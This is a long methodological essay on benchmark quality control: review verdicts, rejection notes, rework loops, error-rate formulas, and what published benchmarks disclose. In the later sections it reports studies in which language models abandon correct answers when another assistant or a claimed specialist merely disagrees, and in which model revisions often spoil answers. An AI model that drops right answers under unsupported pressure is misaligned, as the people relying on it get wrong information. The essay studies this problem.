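The health benchmark JHealthBench-L hid from reviewers who or what wrote the item. This takes almost no effort and should reduce both deference to a senior colleague and the effect of reviewers' opinions about AI. In Beck, Eckman and colleagues' experiment, workers who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. But hiding the source does not remove anchoring. Berzak and colleagues' students did not know whether a person or a parser had produced the answer they were correcting, and it still influenced them.

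Reviewers should also have to give a written reason and a source whether they accept or reject an item. If only rejection takes effort, a tired reviewer has a motive to accept. A tick is not enough, because anchoring persisted when Berzak and colleagues required an explicit mark of approval for each word. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested extra work only for rejections, so the benefit of requiring it for both decisions is an inference.

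An organizer can measure how much seeing a proposed answer affects reviewers in a particular project. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, collected labels for the same objects in photographs with and without a proposed label. The proposal had a clear effect in some datasets and little or none in others. A benchmark team could run a similar test on a few dozen items with planted errors, showing the proposed answer to only some of the reviewers. If both groups catch about the same share of the errors, the cheaper method is probably good enough for that kind of item.

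## Accepting, returning and discarding items

Reviewers give a verdict on each item, whether they answer it blind or check a proposed answer. The steps after the verdict determine whether an error they noticed is removed from the benchmark. An author can misread the reviewer's note, correct one figure but introduce an error in another, or resubmit the same answer until a tired reviewer accepts it.

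### The verdicts

A reviewer needs at least three verdicts: accept the item, return it for rework, or discard it. CrossLex uses similar verdicts. After an item passes a check by three AI models, two reviewers with legal training independently examine it and may accept, revise or reject it. Yang and colleagues had them judge whether the answer follows from the law, whether the cited authority directly supports it, whether the wrong options are plausible but clearly wrong, and whether each rule belongs to the right legal system. Revised items are checked again. If the reviewers disagree, an adjudicator consults the official sources.

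*FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 4,800 Chinese-language items on financial research, gave its two experts only two labels, "valid" and "invalid", plus room for suggested revisions. "Invalid" therefore covers both items that need a different date range and items that should never have been written. Readers cannot tell from the labels how many items the project repaired and how many it dropped.

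Whether to repair or discard an item depends mostly on how much work it took to write. *Legal-DC* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write ten question-and-answer pairs on each of 480 Chinese laws and regulations that affect businesses. The first group of annotators kept the good pairs and dropped the rest, which makes sense when a replacement takes almost no work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. A typical task takes a professional seven hours, and its author supplies the finished work along with the request, so several rounds of repair are worth the effort.

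Reviewers also need a way to say they cannot judge an item, or they will have to guess. In Legal-DC, a dispute group discussed ambiguous cases.

Letting a reviewer correct an item without a second check is riskier. Legal-DC's second group of annotators could replace trivial questions and correct mistakes themselves, and had to write new pairs for any regulation left with fewer than four. The only later step in the schedule is a "final quality verification", which Li, Lan and colleagues do not describe. Letting reviewers fix spelling saves time, but if they change the question, gold answer or source, someone else should review the new version.

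### What a rejection note must contain

The author should be able to repair a returned item from the reviewer's note alone. The reviewer should therefore identify the faulty part, explain what is wrong with it, cite the place in the source that proves it, and state what must change before the item will be accepted. Optional suggestions should be separate, or authors will spend time on style and may miss the error.

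Li, Lan and colleagues publish one rejected item with the reason for rejecting it. The question is how long a food business licence is valid. The model answered three years, but the regulation sets the term at five. The stated reason is that the answer contradicts the regulations and is a hallucination, meaning the model made it up. That is enough to discard the pair, but an author repairing it would also need the name of the regulation, the article and the date of the version in force.

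Financial items often need longer notes because the arithmetic can be right when the method is wrong. *TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021), an early benchmark of 16,552 questions about tables and text in company reports, uses a page of Microsoft's accounts as an example. The table gives fiscal 2019 revenue of $32,622 million for "server products and cloud services", $31,769 million for "Office products and cloud services" and $125,843 million in total. According to a paragraph below the table, commercial cloud revenue was $38.1 billion, most of which is included in those product lines.

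Suppose that an author writes the question "What share of revenue came from the cloud in 2019?" and adds the two product lines to get a gold answer of 51.2%. A poor note would be:

> The answer is wrong. Please check the cloud figure and resubmit.

The author checks the addition, finds that it is correct and resubmits the same answer. A more careful author might find the $38.1 billion and change the answer to 30.3%, but leave "the cloud" in the question, even though the $38.1 billion covers only commercial services. A good note would be:

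> I am returning this item because the answer and the question both need changes. The share is too high because you added two product lines that also include products other than cloud services. The paragraph below the table gives a cloud figure directly. "The cloud" in your question could include consumer services, which this page does not report separately, so the question should use the company's own term for the figure. It should also say "fiscal 2019", because the year ended in June. The resubmitted item should correct the question, answer and calculation, list both the table and the text as sources, and state the rounding. You should also check whether your other questions on this table use the same two lines.

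The last request matters because TAT-QA has at least six questions about each table, and someone who misread a line once has probably done it again. The actual TAT-QA question is about "commercial cloud revenue" and has a gold answer of 30.28%.

The good note deliberately leaves out the correct percentage. If the reviewer supplies it, the author can copy it, and the reviewer will then approve a number that only the reviewer has worked out. It is better for the reviewer to record 30.3% where the author cannot see it and compare it with the author's figure when the item comes back. This may add an extra round, so it is not worth doing for a misplaced decimal point or a wrong page number.

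### Who reworks the item and who sees it next

An item's author should normally revise it, because the author knows what the item is meant to test and can learn from the mistake. If a model wrote the item, a person has to revise it instead. In FinReasoning, a model drafted the questions and answers, and the research team revised items using the experts' comments. At least one expert then checked that each revision had solved the original problem without creating a new one. Only two experts took part, so whoever did this check had already judged the item once.

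TAT-QA separated the roles more clearly. About 30 students of finance and similar subjects wrote the questions. A verifier checked each submission and returned it to its writer if it contained mistakes. Once that verifier was satisfied, a second one inspected and approved the item. The workload was probably the weak point. Five verifiers had to inspect 16,552 questions twice, or about 6,600 inspections each in roughly three months, about 100 per working day. Two of the five also wrote questions, and Zhu, Lei and colleagues do not say whether these two could verify their own.

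In BigFinanceBench, by contrast, the same reviewer and author exchanged comments until they agreed. A reviewer who already knows the item can quickly see whether the author has fixed the problem. But after several exchanges, the reviewer has helped write the item and is less likely to notice a flaw in it. The reviewer may also concentrate on the part that changed.

Using both methods is probably best. The original reviewer confirms that the author has dealt with the note, and a new reviewer then checks the whole item without seeing the earlier comments. In TAT-QA, the approver knew that a colleague had already passed the item, which may have made approval more likely. An earlier approval is easy to hide if some items go straight to the second reviewer.

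GDPval used more people, and each task received at least three human reviews and five on average. OpenAI's models first screened each task for problems such as missing files, but the experts could ignore the models' comments. A generalist then checked that the task met the project's requirements. Next, someone from the same occupation judged whether the task was typical of the work and whether a colleague could complete it with the information provided. A third reviewer worked with the task's author until it met the required standard.

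Most GDPval reviewers started as task writers. The researchers initially reviewed every task themselves to find people who consistently wrote good ones, trained them as reviewers, and made the most skilled of them lead reviewers, who could promote others. This selects people who understand the project, but someone who writes good tasks may be poor at finding other people's errors, and lead reviewers may favour people who share their habits. Testing candidates on tasks with planted errors would help with the first problem, and the research team's regular checks of approved tasks should help with the second.

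The number of people involved can be misleading because it may include the author. Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that, over three phases, three or more physicians wrote and repeatedly adjudicated each rubric in *HealthBench Professional*, an OpenAI benchmark of conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT. OpenMFM's slide summary, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), describes the phases as authorship, independent review and final adjudication. On that account, the minimum of three physicians includes the author and leaves two to check the work, whereas GDPval's minimum of three reviews does not count the author.

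### How many rounds, and when to drop an item

"Three rounds of review" can mean that three people each reviewed an item once, or that one reviewer returned it twice. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a Surge AI benchmark of 70 questions about professional spreadsheets, reports that every task passed three rounds covering the input file, the request, the author's expected reasoning and the rubric criteria. It does not report how often a task went back to its author. A useful description gives both the number of planned reviews and the number of returns.

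BigFinanceBench and GDPval state no limit on how many times an item can be returned. Having no limit avoids wasting expensive work, but every resubmission gives a wrong item another chance to pass. It also favours stubborn authors, because a reviewer who has rejected the same answer three times may give in to finish the job. A sensible limit is two returns, after which someone who has not worked on the item decides whether to accept or drop it. None of these projects tested a limit, so the choice of two is a judgement about cost.

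Some items should go without any rework:

- The source does not settle the question, and the author cannot find one that does.
- Two answers would still be defensible after any reasonable rewording.
- The only possible repair would produce a different question.
- The item duplicates another.

FinReasoning applied a similar rule to its proofreading items, in which a model must find errors planted in a financial text. Reviewers had to remove any planted error that was as obvious as a spelling mistake or so obscure that the experts could not agree on it.

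Fixed targets for the number of items make it harder to discard any. GDPval needed at least 30 tasks per occupation, Legal-DC at least four pairs per regulation, and FinReasoning has exactly 200 items for each of nine kinds of text error. A reviewer who knows that a discard will leave a gap has a reason to accept a doubtful item. An organizer who commissions more items than the benchmark needs lets reviewers discard freely and avoids having to write replacements at the end, when there is the least time to review them.

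Deadlines speed up corrections but can encourage superficial ones. Legal-DC's project director checked a random 10% of each annotator's documents, and annotators had 24 hours to correct any problems. A day is enough to fix a wrong article number, but perhaps not to work out how two regulations interact. The 10% sample is a bigger concern, because if an annotator mishandled 5 of their 96 documents, a random sample of 10 would miss all five 57% of the time. If the sample contains a serious error, the organizer should check the rest of that annotator's work.

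### What the projects disclose

The table shows the review results that the seven projects report. A dash means the description of the review gives no figure. For HealthBench Professional, the description consists of OpenAI's abstract and OpenMFM's summary.

| Benchmark and final size | First-round rejection rate | Reasons for rejection | Reviews per item | Share discarded | Errors found afterwards |
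|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-QA, 16,552 | – | – | 2, plus any returns | – | – |
| CrossLex, 6,149 | – | – | 2, plus another check if revised | – | – |
| FinReasoning, 4,800 | 6.7% and 8.7% for the two experts | Examples only | 2, plus another check if revised | – | – |
| Legal-DC, 2,475 | 35% | Counts for four reasons | 3 (one, then two more) | At least 48% | – |
| GDPval, 1,320 | – | – | 5 on average, at least 3 | – | About 8% of tasks rated underspecified |
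| GDP.xlsx, 70 | – | – | 3 rounds | – | – |
| HealthBench Professional, 525 | – | – | 3 phases, including authorship | – | – |

The first-round rejection rate shows how much work the reviewers had to do. A low rate can mean that the authors were careful or that the reviewers were not, so readers also need evidence of how well the reviewers detect errors. In FinReasoning, one expert marked 321 items invalid and the other 419, and they disagreed on 176. Both therefore rejected 282 items, and at least one rejected 458, or 9.5% of the total. Working alone, the first expert would have passed 137 of those 458 items and the second 39. Some of these disagreements may have been over taste, but they are a good argument for a second reviewer.

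Without the reasons, a rejection rate says little about wrong answers. Li, Lan and colleagues divide their 1,680 first-round rejections as follows:

| Reason | Pairs | Share of rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Question too trivial | 650 | 38.7% |
| Inaccurate answer | 490 | 29.2% |
| Ambiguous question | 311 | 18.5% |
| Duplicate or near-duplicate | 229 | 13.6% |

Annotators rejected 35% of the 4,800 candidate question-answer pairs, but only 10% for an inaccurate answer. That fits an earlier trial on 50 documents, in which 91% of the model's answers were accurate. The 10% may be slightly low, because each rejected pair is counted under only one reason, and some pairs rejected for trivial questions probably had wrong answers too.

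Reporting how many times each item was returned would help readers find the risky ones. An item returned three times probably has a difficult source or an unclear question, so an auditor with time for 50 items could start with items like that. None of the seven projects reports this number. GDPval's average of five reviews comes closest, but it combines planned reviews with repeat reviews.

The share of items discarded shows whether reviewers could actually remove them. FinReasoning's guidelines require experts to remove some kinds of item, yet the review began and ended with 4,800 items. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues do not say whether they repaired every faulty item or replaced the ones they removed. Any replacements would need a full review of their own.

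Legal-DC has a similar gap, since it gives no reasons for the removals in its second round. The first round left 3,120 pairs and the final benchmark has 2,475, so the second round removed at least 645, or about a fifth. These may mostly have been trivial questions, which would mean the first annotators had lower standards of relevance. But if most had wrong answers, the first review missed more than 300 inaccurate answers while catching 490. Annotators also had to write new pairs in the first round for any regulation with fewer than four, but the published counts don't account for them, since 4,800 initial pairs minus 1,680 removed is exactly 3,120.

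Li, Lan and colleagues also report working hours. Annotators in the first round spent an average of 6.2 hours each. If that is the total, each of them judged 960 pairs at about 23 seconds per pair, including the time to read 96 regulations in full. In the second round, the average was 3.8 hours, or about 11 seconds per pair. Nobody can carefully check a legal answer against a full regulation at that speed, so the kappa of 0.83 for choosing which pairs to keep is not evidence of careful checking. This criticism is possible only because the project published its hours, and annotators on projects that don't publish theirs may have worked just as fast.

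Errors found after a review are the most direct evidence of its quality, but this evidence is also the least common. In GDPval, professionals who later graded the finished work also rated the instructions, and found about 8% of tasks underspecified, even though every task had passed at least three reviews. That figure doesn't cover errors in the answers. For GDP.xlsx, even a very low error rate would matter, because an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. If 1% of the 791 criteria were wrong, each in a different task, correct responses could fail on about 8 of the 70 tasks.

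Readers can seldom make up for missing figures by checking the items themselves. Surge AI keeps 67 of the 70 GDP.xlsx tasks private to stop developers from training on them. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares medical benchmarks, found that only 104 of 388 (27%) provided enough material for others to rerun them directly, and 93 had released none. Projects can have good reasons for secrecy, such as patient privacy, but they can publish review statistics without revealing any questions.

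Collecting those statistics takes little effort if the organizer sets up the log before review begins. Each time a reviewer gives a verdict, the log should record the item and its version, the reviewer, the verdict, the part at fault, the reason and the time spent. It should keep every entry, including those for discarded items, unlike BigFinanceBench's log, which kept only the final state of each comment thread. A complete log supplies every column of the table except the last, which requires rechecking a sample of accepted items.

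## How rejection and rework change the error rate

A complete review log records how many items reviewers returned, but a score depends on how many wrong gold answers remain at the end. These numbers can differ greatly because reviewers miss some errors, authors fail to fix some of the errors that reviewers find, and a mistaken rejection can lead an author to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

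### One round of review

Five rates determine the outcome. The example values are only illustrative and do not come from any project.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of submitted items whose gold answer is wrong | 15% |
| s | Detection rate: the chance that a reviewer rejects a wrong answer | 70% |
| f | False rejection rate: the chance that a reviewer rejects a right answer | 10% |
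| r | Repair rate: the chance that rework makes a rejected wrong answer right | 80% |
| d | Damage rate: the chance that rework makes a rejected right answer wrong | 10% |

Suppose that authors submit 1,000 items, of which 150 have wrong gold answers. The reviewers reject 105 of those 150 and 85 of the 850 right ones, so 190 items go back for rework. If the project then accepts the reworked items without another look, three groups of wrong answers remain:

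- 45 that the reviewers missed, or p(1 − s)
- 21 that the reviewers caught but the authors failed to fix, or ps(1 − r)
- 8.5 that were right until an author changed them after a mistaken rejection, or (1 − p)fd

That makes 74.5 wrong answers, about 7.5% of the items and half of the original 15%. As a formula:

wrong share after one round = p(1 − s) + ps(1 − r) + (1 − p)fd

The first group is the largest, and better rework cannot shrink it, because nobody sends those items back.

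### Looping until acceptance, or discarding

Most projects review the reworked items again. If all five rates stay the same in every round, the 1,000 items go through the loop like this:

| Review | Items reviewed | Wrong among them | Wrong but accepted | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 150 | 45 | 190 |
| Second | 190 | 29.5 | 8.9 | 36.7 |
| Third | 36.7 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 7.1 |

Later reviews add about 0.4 wrong answers, for a total of 56, or 5.6%. The exact figure comes from two equations. Let A be the chance that an item which is wrong when it enters a review is eventually accepted with a wrong answer, and B the same chance for an item that is right:

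A = (1 − s) + s[(1 − r)A + rB]

B = f[dA + (1 − d)B]

The example values give A = 0.351 and B = 0.0039, so the final share of wrong answers is 0.15 × 0.351 + 0.85 × 0.0039 = 0.056.

A project could instead discard every rejected item. That would remove 190 items (19%), which may be the most important ones for the benchmark, and leave 45 wrong answers among the other 810. The error rate is again 5.6%, but only by coincidence. If authors could repair only 30% of the wrong answers returned to them, rework would leave an error rate of 9.4%, while discarding would still leave 5.6%. An organizer who doubts that the authors can fix their own mistakes should therefore discard more of the rejected items instead of returning them.

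Better detection lowers the error rate more than better rework does. If authors fix every wrong answer sent back to them and never spoil a correct one, the error rate after review and rework is still 4.5%. It falls to 2.0% with the original authors if reviewers catch 90% of errors.

The table also shows that a limit on returns would affect few items, since only about 7 of the 1,000 are still unresolved after two returns. *Calpric* (Qiu, Lie and Austin, 2023) used a limit of this kind when crowd workers labelled passages from privacy policies. If the workers did not agree closely enough on a passage, the system asked for new labels, and after a fixed number of attempts it set the passage aside as ambiguous. Qiu and colleagues accept that this discards some usable passages.

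Assuming that the rates stay the same is optimistic. Items that come back twice are probably harder than average, and a reviewer may look less carefully the second time. If the detection rate fell to 35% for resubmitted items, the loop would leave an error rate of 6.7% instead of 5.6%. Some projects deliberately narrow the second review. In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark that involves reading text from document images, an inspector tags errors, returns the document and then rechecks the flagged areas. The recheck will miss any error the annotator introduces elsewhere.

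### When rework stops helping

The formula for one round simplifies to p − psr + (1 − p)fd. Rework therefore lowers the error rate only when psr, the share of items it repairs, exceeds (1 − p)fd, the share it damages. In the example, authors repair 84 items and damage 8.5, a net reduction of 75.5 errors.

If the authors were much better and only 2% of the submitted answers were wrong, the reviewers would reject 14 of the 20 wrong answers and 98 of the 980 right ones in a set of 1,000. The authors would repair 11.2 of the rejected wrong answers and damage 9.8 of the rejected right ones. After 112 returns, the error rate would have fallen from 2.0% to 1.86%. This single round would make the benchmark worse if fewer than about 1.75% of the submitted answers were wrong.

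A second review of reworked items catches many of the errors that rework introduces. With a starting error rate of 2%, repeating review and rework until every item is accepted leaves 1.1% of items wrong, and the starting error rate at which the process breaks even falls to about 0.6%. Reducing false rejections would also help, for instance by requiring a reviewer to cite the passage that contradicts the gold answer before returning an item that has already passed one careful check.

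Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, derive the same condition for yes-or-no decisions, where changing a wrong answer always makes it right. If 90% of the answers are initially right, revision helps only when a wrong answer is more than nine times as likely to change as a right one. At 98%, it must be more than 49 times as likely. In the example above, the ratio of repair to damage is sr/fd = 0.56/0.01 = 56, which is only just enough.

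### Reviewers who miss the same errors

A second reviewer can catch most of the errors that the first one missed if the two tend to miss different ones. Suppose that 15% of submitted items contain errors, each reviewer catches 70% of them, and the project removes every error that either reviewer catches. If the reviewers miss errors independently, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them, leaving errors in 0.15 × 0.09 = 1.35% of the submitted items. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second reviewer catches nothing new and the figure is 4.5%. In either case, the project could truthfully report that two specialists had reviewed every item.

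Real reviewers are somewhere in between, even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy, with a 95% chance of detection, and half are hard, with a 45% chance, so the average is still 70%. Both reviewers then miss 0.25% of the easy errors and about 30% of the hard ones, which leaves 2.3% of the submitted items wrong, nearly all because of hard errors. The crowd workers who checked greenhouse gas figures showed a similar gap in detection rates between wrong digits and errors that broke the task's written rules.

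Reviewers can miss the same errors because they had the same outdated training, relied on the same legal commentary or saw the same proposed answer. It therefore makes sense for the second reviewer to use a different method from the first. For example, if the first checked the author's steps, the second could recalculate the answer from the original filing. A third reviewer with the same background and instructions will probably catch fewer additional errors than a calculation that assumes independent reviewers would predict.

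A second reviewer also adds false rejections. If two independent reviewers each reject 10% of right answers, 19% of right answers will be rejected by at least one of them. A project that discarded every item rejected by either reviewer would lose 298 of its 1,000 items, most of them with right answers. The remaining 702 items would have an error rate of 1.9%.

### What studies of rework have measured

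The most direct measurement of repair and damage comes from a study of language models. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers. It got 52 right. A reviewing model then accepted or rejected each solution without seeing the reference answer, and after a rejection the first model revised its work once, with the reviewer's critique in front of it. Tanveer repeated the review of the same 100 solutions with three different reviewers:

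| | Same model as the solver | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy (52% without review) | 58% | 64% | 52% |
| Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected, of 52 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Repair: wrong to right | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage: right to wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscorrection: wrong to a different wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| No change, answer wrong | 9 | 3 | 2 |
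| No change, answer right | 15 | 1 | 0 |

The reviewer that caught the most errors did not produce the best result. When the model reviewed its own work, it found 85% of the errors but also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and its critiques led to few repairs. The improvement from 52% to 58% could easily be due to chance. The second reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, caught only 56% of the errors, but 27 of its 28 rejections were justified. The weakest reviewer, which could solve almost none of the problems itself, changed no final answers and roughly doubled the cost.

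The repair rate was 22% under self-review and 44% under gpt-oss-20b, far below the 80% in the example above. At rates that low, discarding rejected answers gives a lower error rate than reworking them. After gpt-oss-20b's review and the rework, 36% of the answers were wrong. Dropping the 28 rejected answers would have left 21 wrong ones among 72, or 29%. Under self-review, 42% were wrong after the rework. Discarding would have reduced that to 17%, but left only 41 answers.

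This was a small pilot with cheap models, and the 6-point difference in final accuracy between self-review and gpt-oss-20b was not statistically significant. Reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of a long solution, and 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews hit a usage limit and were counted as acceptances. Self-review caught more of the model's errors than any other reviewer did, so the result doesn't support the idea that a model cannot detect its own errors.

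Low repair rates are common in older models. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied models that debated each other or reconsidered their own work. When a model changed its answer, the new one was wrong 53% to 94% of the time, depending on the model, test and method. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) told five models which of their answers to four-option mathematics questions were wrong, but not why. The models corrected 17% to 41% of these answers. Picking at random from the other three options would have corrected 33%. Today's leading models may do better, but a project that uses a model to draft and repair items should measure the repair rate before relying on it.

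Explaining why an item was rejected seems to reduce errors substantially. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate published mathematics into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. In a trial on ten definitions and theorems, human judges found 6 translations correct without review, 7 when a reviewing model answered only "accept" or "reject", and 9 when it also explained what was wrong. With a checklist that the system had improved from earlier failures, all 10 were correct. Ten items are too few to show how large the effect is, but the improvement supports using the detailed rejection notes described earlier.

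In the same project, the reviewing model issued 16 rejections across the 14 sections of one part of a book, so the translations needed 30 reviews in total. Three sections passed on the first review, seven on the second, three on the third and one on the fourth. Nie and colleagues say that acceptance does not prove that every remaining translation choice is correct. Lean cannot prove this either, because it checks only whether a proof establishes the translated statement, which may differ from the one in the book. One early translation listed a theorem's conclusions among its assumptions, which made the proof trivial. The mistake became apparent only when a later proof needed the theorem and could not use it.

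A section that passed the first time could still need changes later. Section 10 had no rejections, but the system later modified 82 of its 914 definitions and theorems, the highest share of any section, to make the parts of the project fit together. One mismatch can require many changes, so 82 is not a count of errors. Still, it suggests that an auditor should not skip the items that passed most easily.

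These results all concern models. No published study seems to count how many wrong answers human specialists correct, and how many right answers they spoil, when they rework rejected items, though a wider search might find one. The nearest human evidence comes from Tao and colleagues, who also asked crowd workers to reconsider an earlier answer, either their own or another worker's. The workers' average accuracy rose from 83% to 88% on the mathematics questions and from 38% to 40% on questions about the timing of events, while most of the models stayed about the same. People may therefore correct more answers than they spoil, but these workers were not specialists, and nobody had rejected the answers they were reconsidering.

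Professional projects sometimes report how often they revised items, which is less informative than repair and damage rates. In *Finch* (2025), a benchmark of finance and accounting work in spreadsheets, about 40% of tasks went through at least one round of revision, and more than 20 tasks went through three or more. Those figures show that the reviewers were active, but calculating repair and damage rates also requires knowing which answers were right before and after each revision.

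### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

An organizer cannot infer the detection rate from the rejection rate. Reviewers in the main example reject 19% of items. If only 5% of the answers were wrong, reviewers who caught 90% of the errors and also rejected about 15% of the right answers would have roughly the same rejection rate. To tell these cases apart, the organizer needs items whose answers are already known to be right or wrong.

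The organizer can also use the screening test for candidate reviewers during the review, by putting its mix of correct items and planted errors into the normal queue without labels. A rejection should count as a detection only if the reviewer's note identifies the planted error, because a reviewer who objects to the wording of an altered item has not found the wrong answer. The organizer must remove or restore every altered item before release.

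With both rates, the organizer can estimate p, the share of submitted answers that were wrong. If reviewers reject a share q of the ordinary items, then p = (q − f)/(s − f). In the main example, this is (0.19 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10) = 0.15.

*WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian and English benchmark of stereotypes about veterans and displaced people. Each item has a stereotype, a sentence that counters it and an unrelated sentence about the same group. In the second round of review, volunteers used an app that showed one item per card, and about one card in ten was a control with a planted error. Volunteers flagged the error in 79.8% of 109 control-card reviews (95% confidence interval about 71% to 86%, treating the reviews as independent).

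Every control card contained an error, so the cards measure how often checkers caught errors but not how often they rejected correct items. The planted errors were fairly obvious, such as a typo in a long word or a countering sentence taken from a different stereotype. It is much harder to notice that an answer relies on a repealed statute.

The reviewers agreed on ordinary items about as often as chance would predict, which is a further reason for caution. Two reviewers gave the same verdict 83.4% of the time in the first round and 49.7% of the time in the second. These rates are not directly comparable, because the second round included every item that someone had flagged in the first and so contained far more doubtful ones. Reviewers who each accept 90.5% of items at random would agree 83% of the time, and reviewers who each accept 47.8% would agree 50% of the time. A chance-corrected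 measure similar to kappa was 0.03 in the first round and −0.01 in the second.

The volunteers in the second round could therefore find most planted errors and still agree about the real items no more often than chance. Some of the disagreement was probably about style, which two careful people can judge differently. Even so, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors on control cards may not catch 80% of the real ones.

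Detection can also change during a session. Volunteers rejected 31% of the first five cards they saw and 7% of those after the fiftieth, while the median time per card fell from 44 seconds to 17. Part of the decline occurred because volunteers who reviewed many cards rejected fewer from the start. But each of the six volunteers who reviewed at least 40 cards also rejected a smaller share after the twentieth card than before it. Control items should therefore appear throughout a session.

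Results for individual reviewers matter as well as the average. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters rechecked lists of translation errors that included some invented ones. The median rater left 8.8% of the invented errors unchanged for Chinese to English and 13.5% for English to German, but one rater left 78.8%. If five reviewers check equal shares, and one misses 79% of errors while the others each miss 10%, that one reviewer accounts for about two-thirds of the missed errors.

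A modest number of control items can identify a reviewer who often rejects correct answers, but it cannot show whether rework will reduce errors when the decision is close. If reviewers reject 10 of 100 unaltered items, the false rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.5% to 17%. When 2% of submitted answers are wrong, a single round of rework lowers the error rate if false rejections are at 5.5% but raises it if they are at 17%.

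### Authors who give in

The damage rate depends on how authors respond to a mistaken rejection. In Tanveer's study, the solver kept its correct answer after 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections from self-review and switched to a wrong answer after the other three. If it had switched to a wrong answer in all 18 cases, accuracy would have fallen to 43%, below the 52% without review. A project with a poor reviewer can therefore report little damage if its authors rarely change rejected answers.

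Human authors may be more compliant, especially if the reviewer is senior to them or decides whether they get paid. Specialists sometimes abandon right answers under much weaker pressure, as the pathologists did after wrong advice from an AI. Tang and Lin tested how models respond to another assistant's claimed expertise, using 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant disagreed but gave no reason. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its right answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when the other assistant was described as a specialist in the field.

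Disagreement from a supposed specialist lowered the accuracy of all five models in the main test, by between 1.9 and 16.1 points. The specialist label did not always add to the loss, since Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.4 points more accurate when the dissenter had the label than when it was anonymous. Of the four newer models that Tang and Lin tested on a smaller set, only Claude Opus 4.8 revised its answers selectively enough to avoid losing accuracy.

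Deference is most harmful when the same reviewer checks the reworked item. Suppose authors change half of the right answers that reviewers mistakenly reject. If a new reviewer checks the reworked items and catches the usual 70% of errors, the loop in the main example leaves about 7% of answers wrong. If the original reviewer checks them, the loop leaves about 10% wrong, because the reviewer accepts the wrong answers they wanted.

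Authors need a way to defend an answer that has been rejected. The simplest is a third option beside "revised" and "withdrawn", in which the author keeps the answer, cites the source for it and sends the item to someone else for a decision. An organizer can estimate how often authors give in to mistaken rejections by sending them a few for answers that it has already verified. It should tell authors beforehand that some rejections will be tests, and restore any correct answers that authors change in response.

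### Pay and deadlines

Pay can affect every rate in the model. An author who earns money only for accepted items has a reason to agree with any reviewer, which raises the damage rate. A reviewer who earns a fixed fee for each finished item earns less per hour by returning items, because writing a good note and rereading the item takes longer than accepting it. A deadline has a similar effect. If time pressure lowered the detection rate from 70% to 50%, the loop in the main example would leave 8.9% of items wrong instead of 5.6%.

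These effects are likely, but direct evidence from benchmark reviews is scarce. In its second round, WarBias tried to reward accuracy without paying anyone. Its leaderboard multiplied the number of cards a volunteer had reviewed by their accuracy on control cards, and the app warned people who answered in under three seconds. Makovska and colleagues did not compare this with another reward scheme, so the leaderboard's effect is unknown. Because all the control cards contained errors, the leaderboard also rewarded volunteers for rejecting too many cards.

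It is safer to pay reviewers for their time, at the same rate whether they accept or reject, and to pay authors for rework that a reviewer requests. Any bonus should depend on both altered and unaltered control items, so that reviewers can't earn it by accepting everything or rejecting everything. The bonus itself probably won't help much, since a reward for the most accurate tenth of workers made no real difference in the greenhouse gas experiment. The project also needs to budget for returned items. At the example rates, 1,000 items require about 1,235 reviews and 235 rounds of rework. If the schedule allows only 1,000 reviews, reviewers will have to accept items that they should have sent back.

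## Which items survive review

Rework changes some of a benchmark's gold answers, and review also changes which items are in it. Benchmark builders often keep only the items on which experts agree, only those that models get wrong, or only those on which several models agree with the gold answer. Each rule favours some kinds of item over others, so the finished benchmark can be a poor sample of the work it is supposed to represent. Keeping only the items that models get wrong can also leave the benchmark with a higher share of wrong gold answers than there was among the submitted items.

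### Keeping only what experts agree on

*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models refuse requests that would breach professional codes of ethics in finance, law and medicine. One request asks how to hide losses from clients without violating reporting laws. The correct response is always to refuse or to redirect the user to something ethical. Three experts in the relevant field independently judged each request and its model response. Hui and colleagues kept only the items that all three approved, because they treated a two-to-one vote as a sign of ambiguity.

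The project generated 1,000 candidate requests per field and ended with 911 in finance, 887 in law and 837 in medicine. An earlier step removed vague requests, so the unanimity rule explains only part of the loss. Hui and colleagues report that rejections were most common in medicine and law, where edge cases made it harder to judge whether a request was harmful.

*TriBench-Ko* used a milder rule. Its three attorneys reviewed every item independently, then discussed the labels with the person who had written them, and the project excluded any item on which the four could not agree. Discussion can save a good item that one attorney misread, which TRIDENT's rule would have excluded, but it can also produce agreement because someone gave in. The account of the review omits the number of excluded items, so readers cannot tell whether the remaining 1,414 are nearly all of the original set or only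 the easier part.

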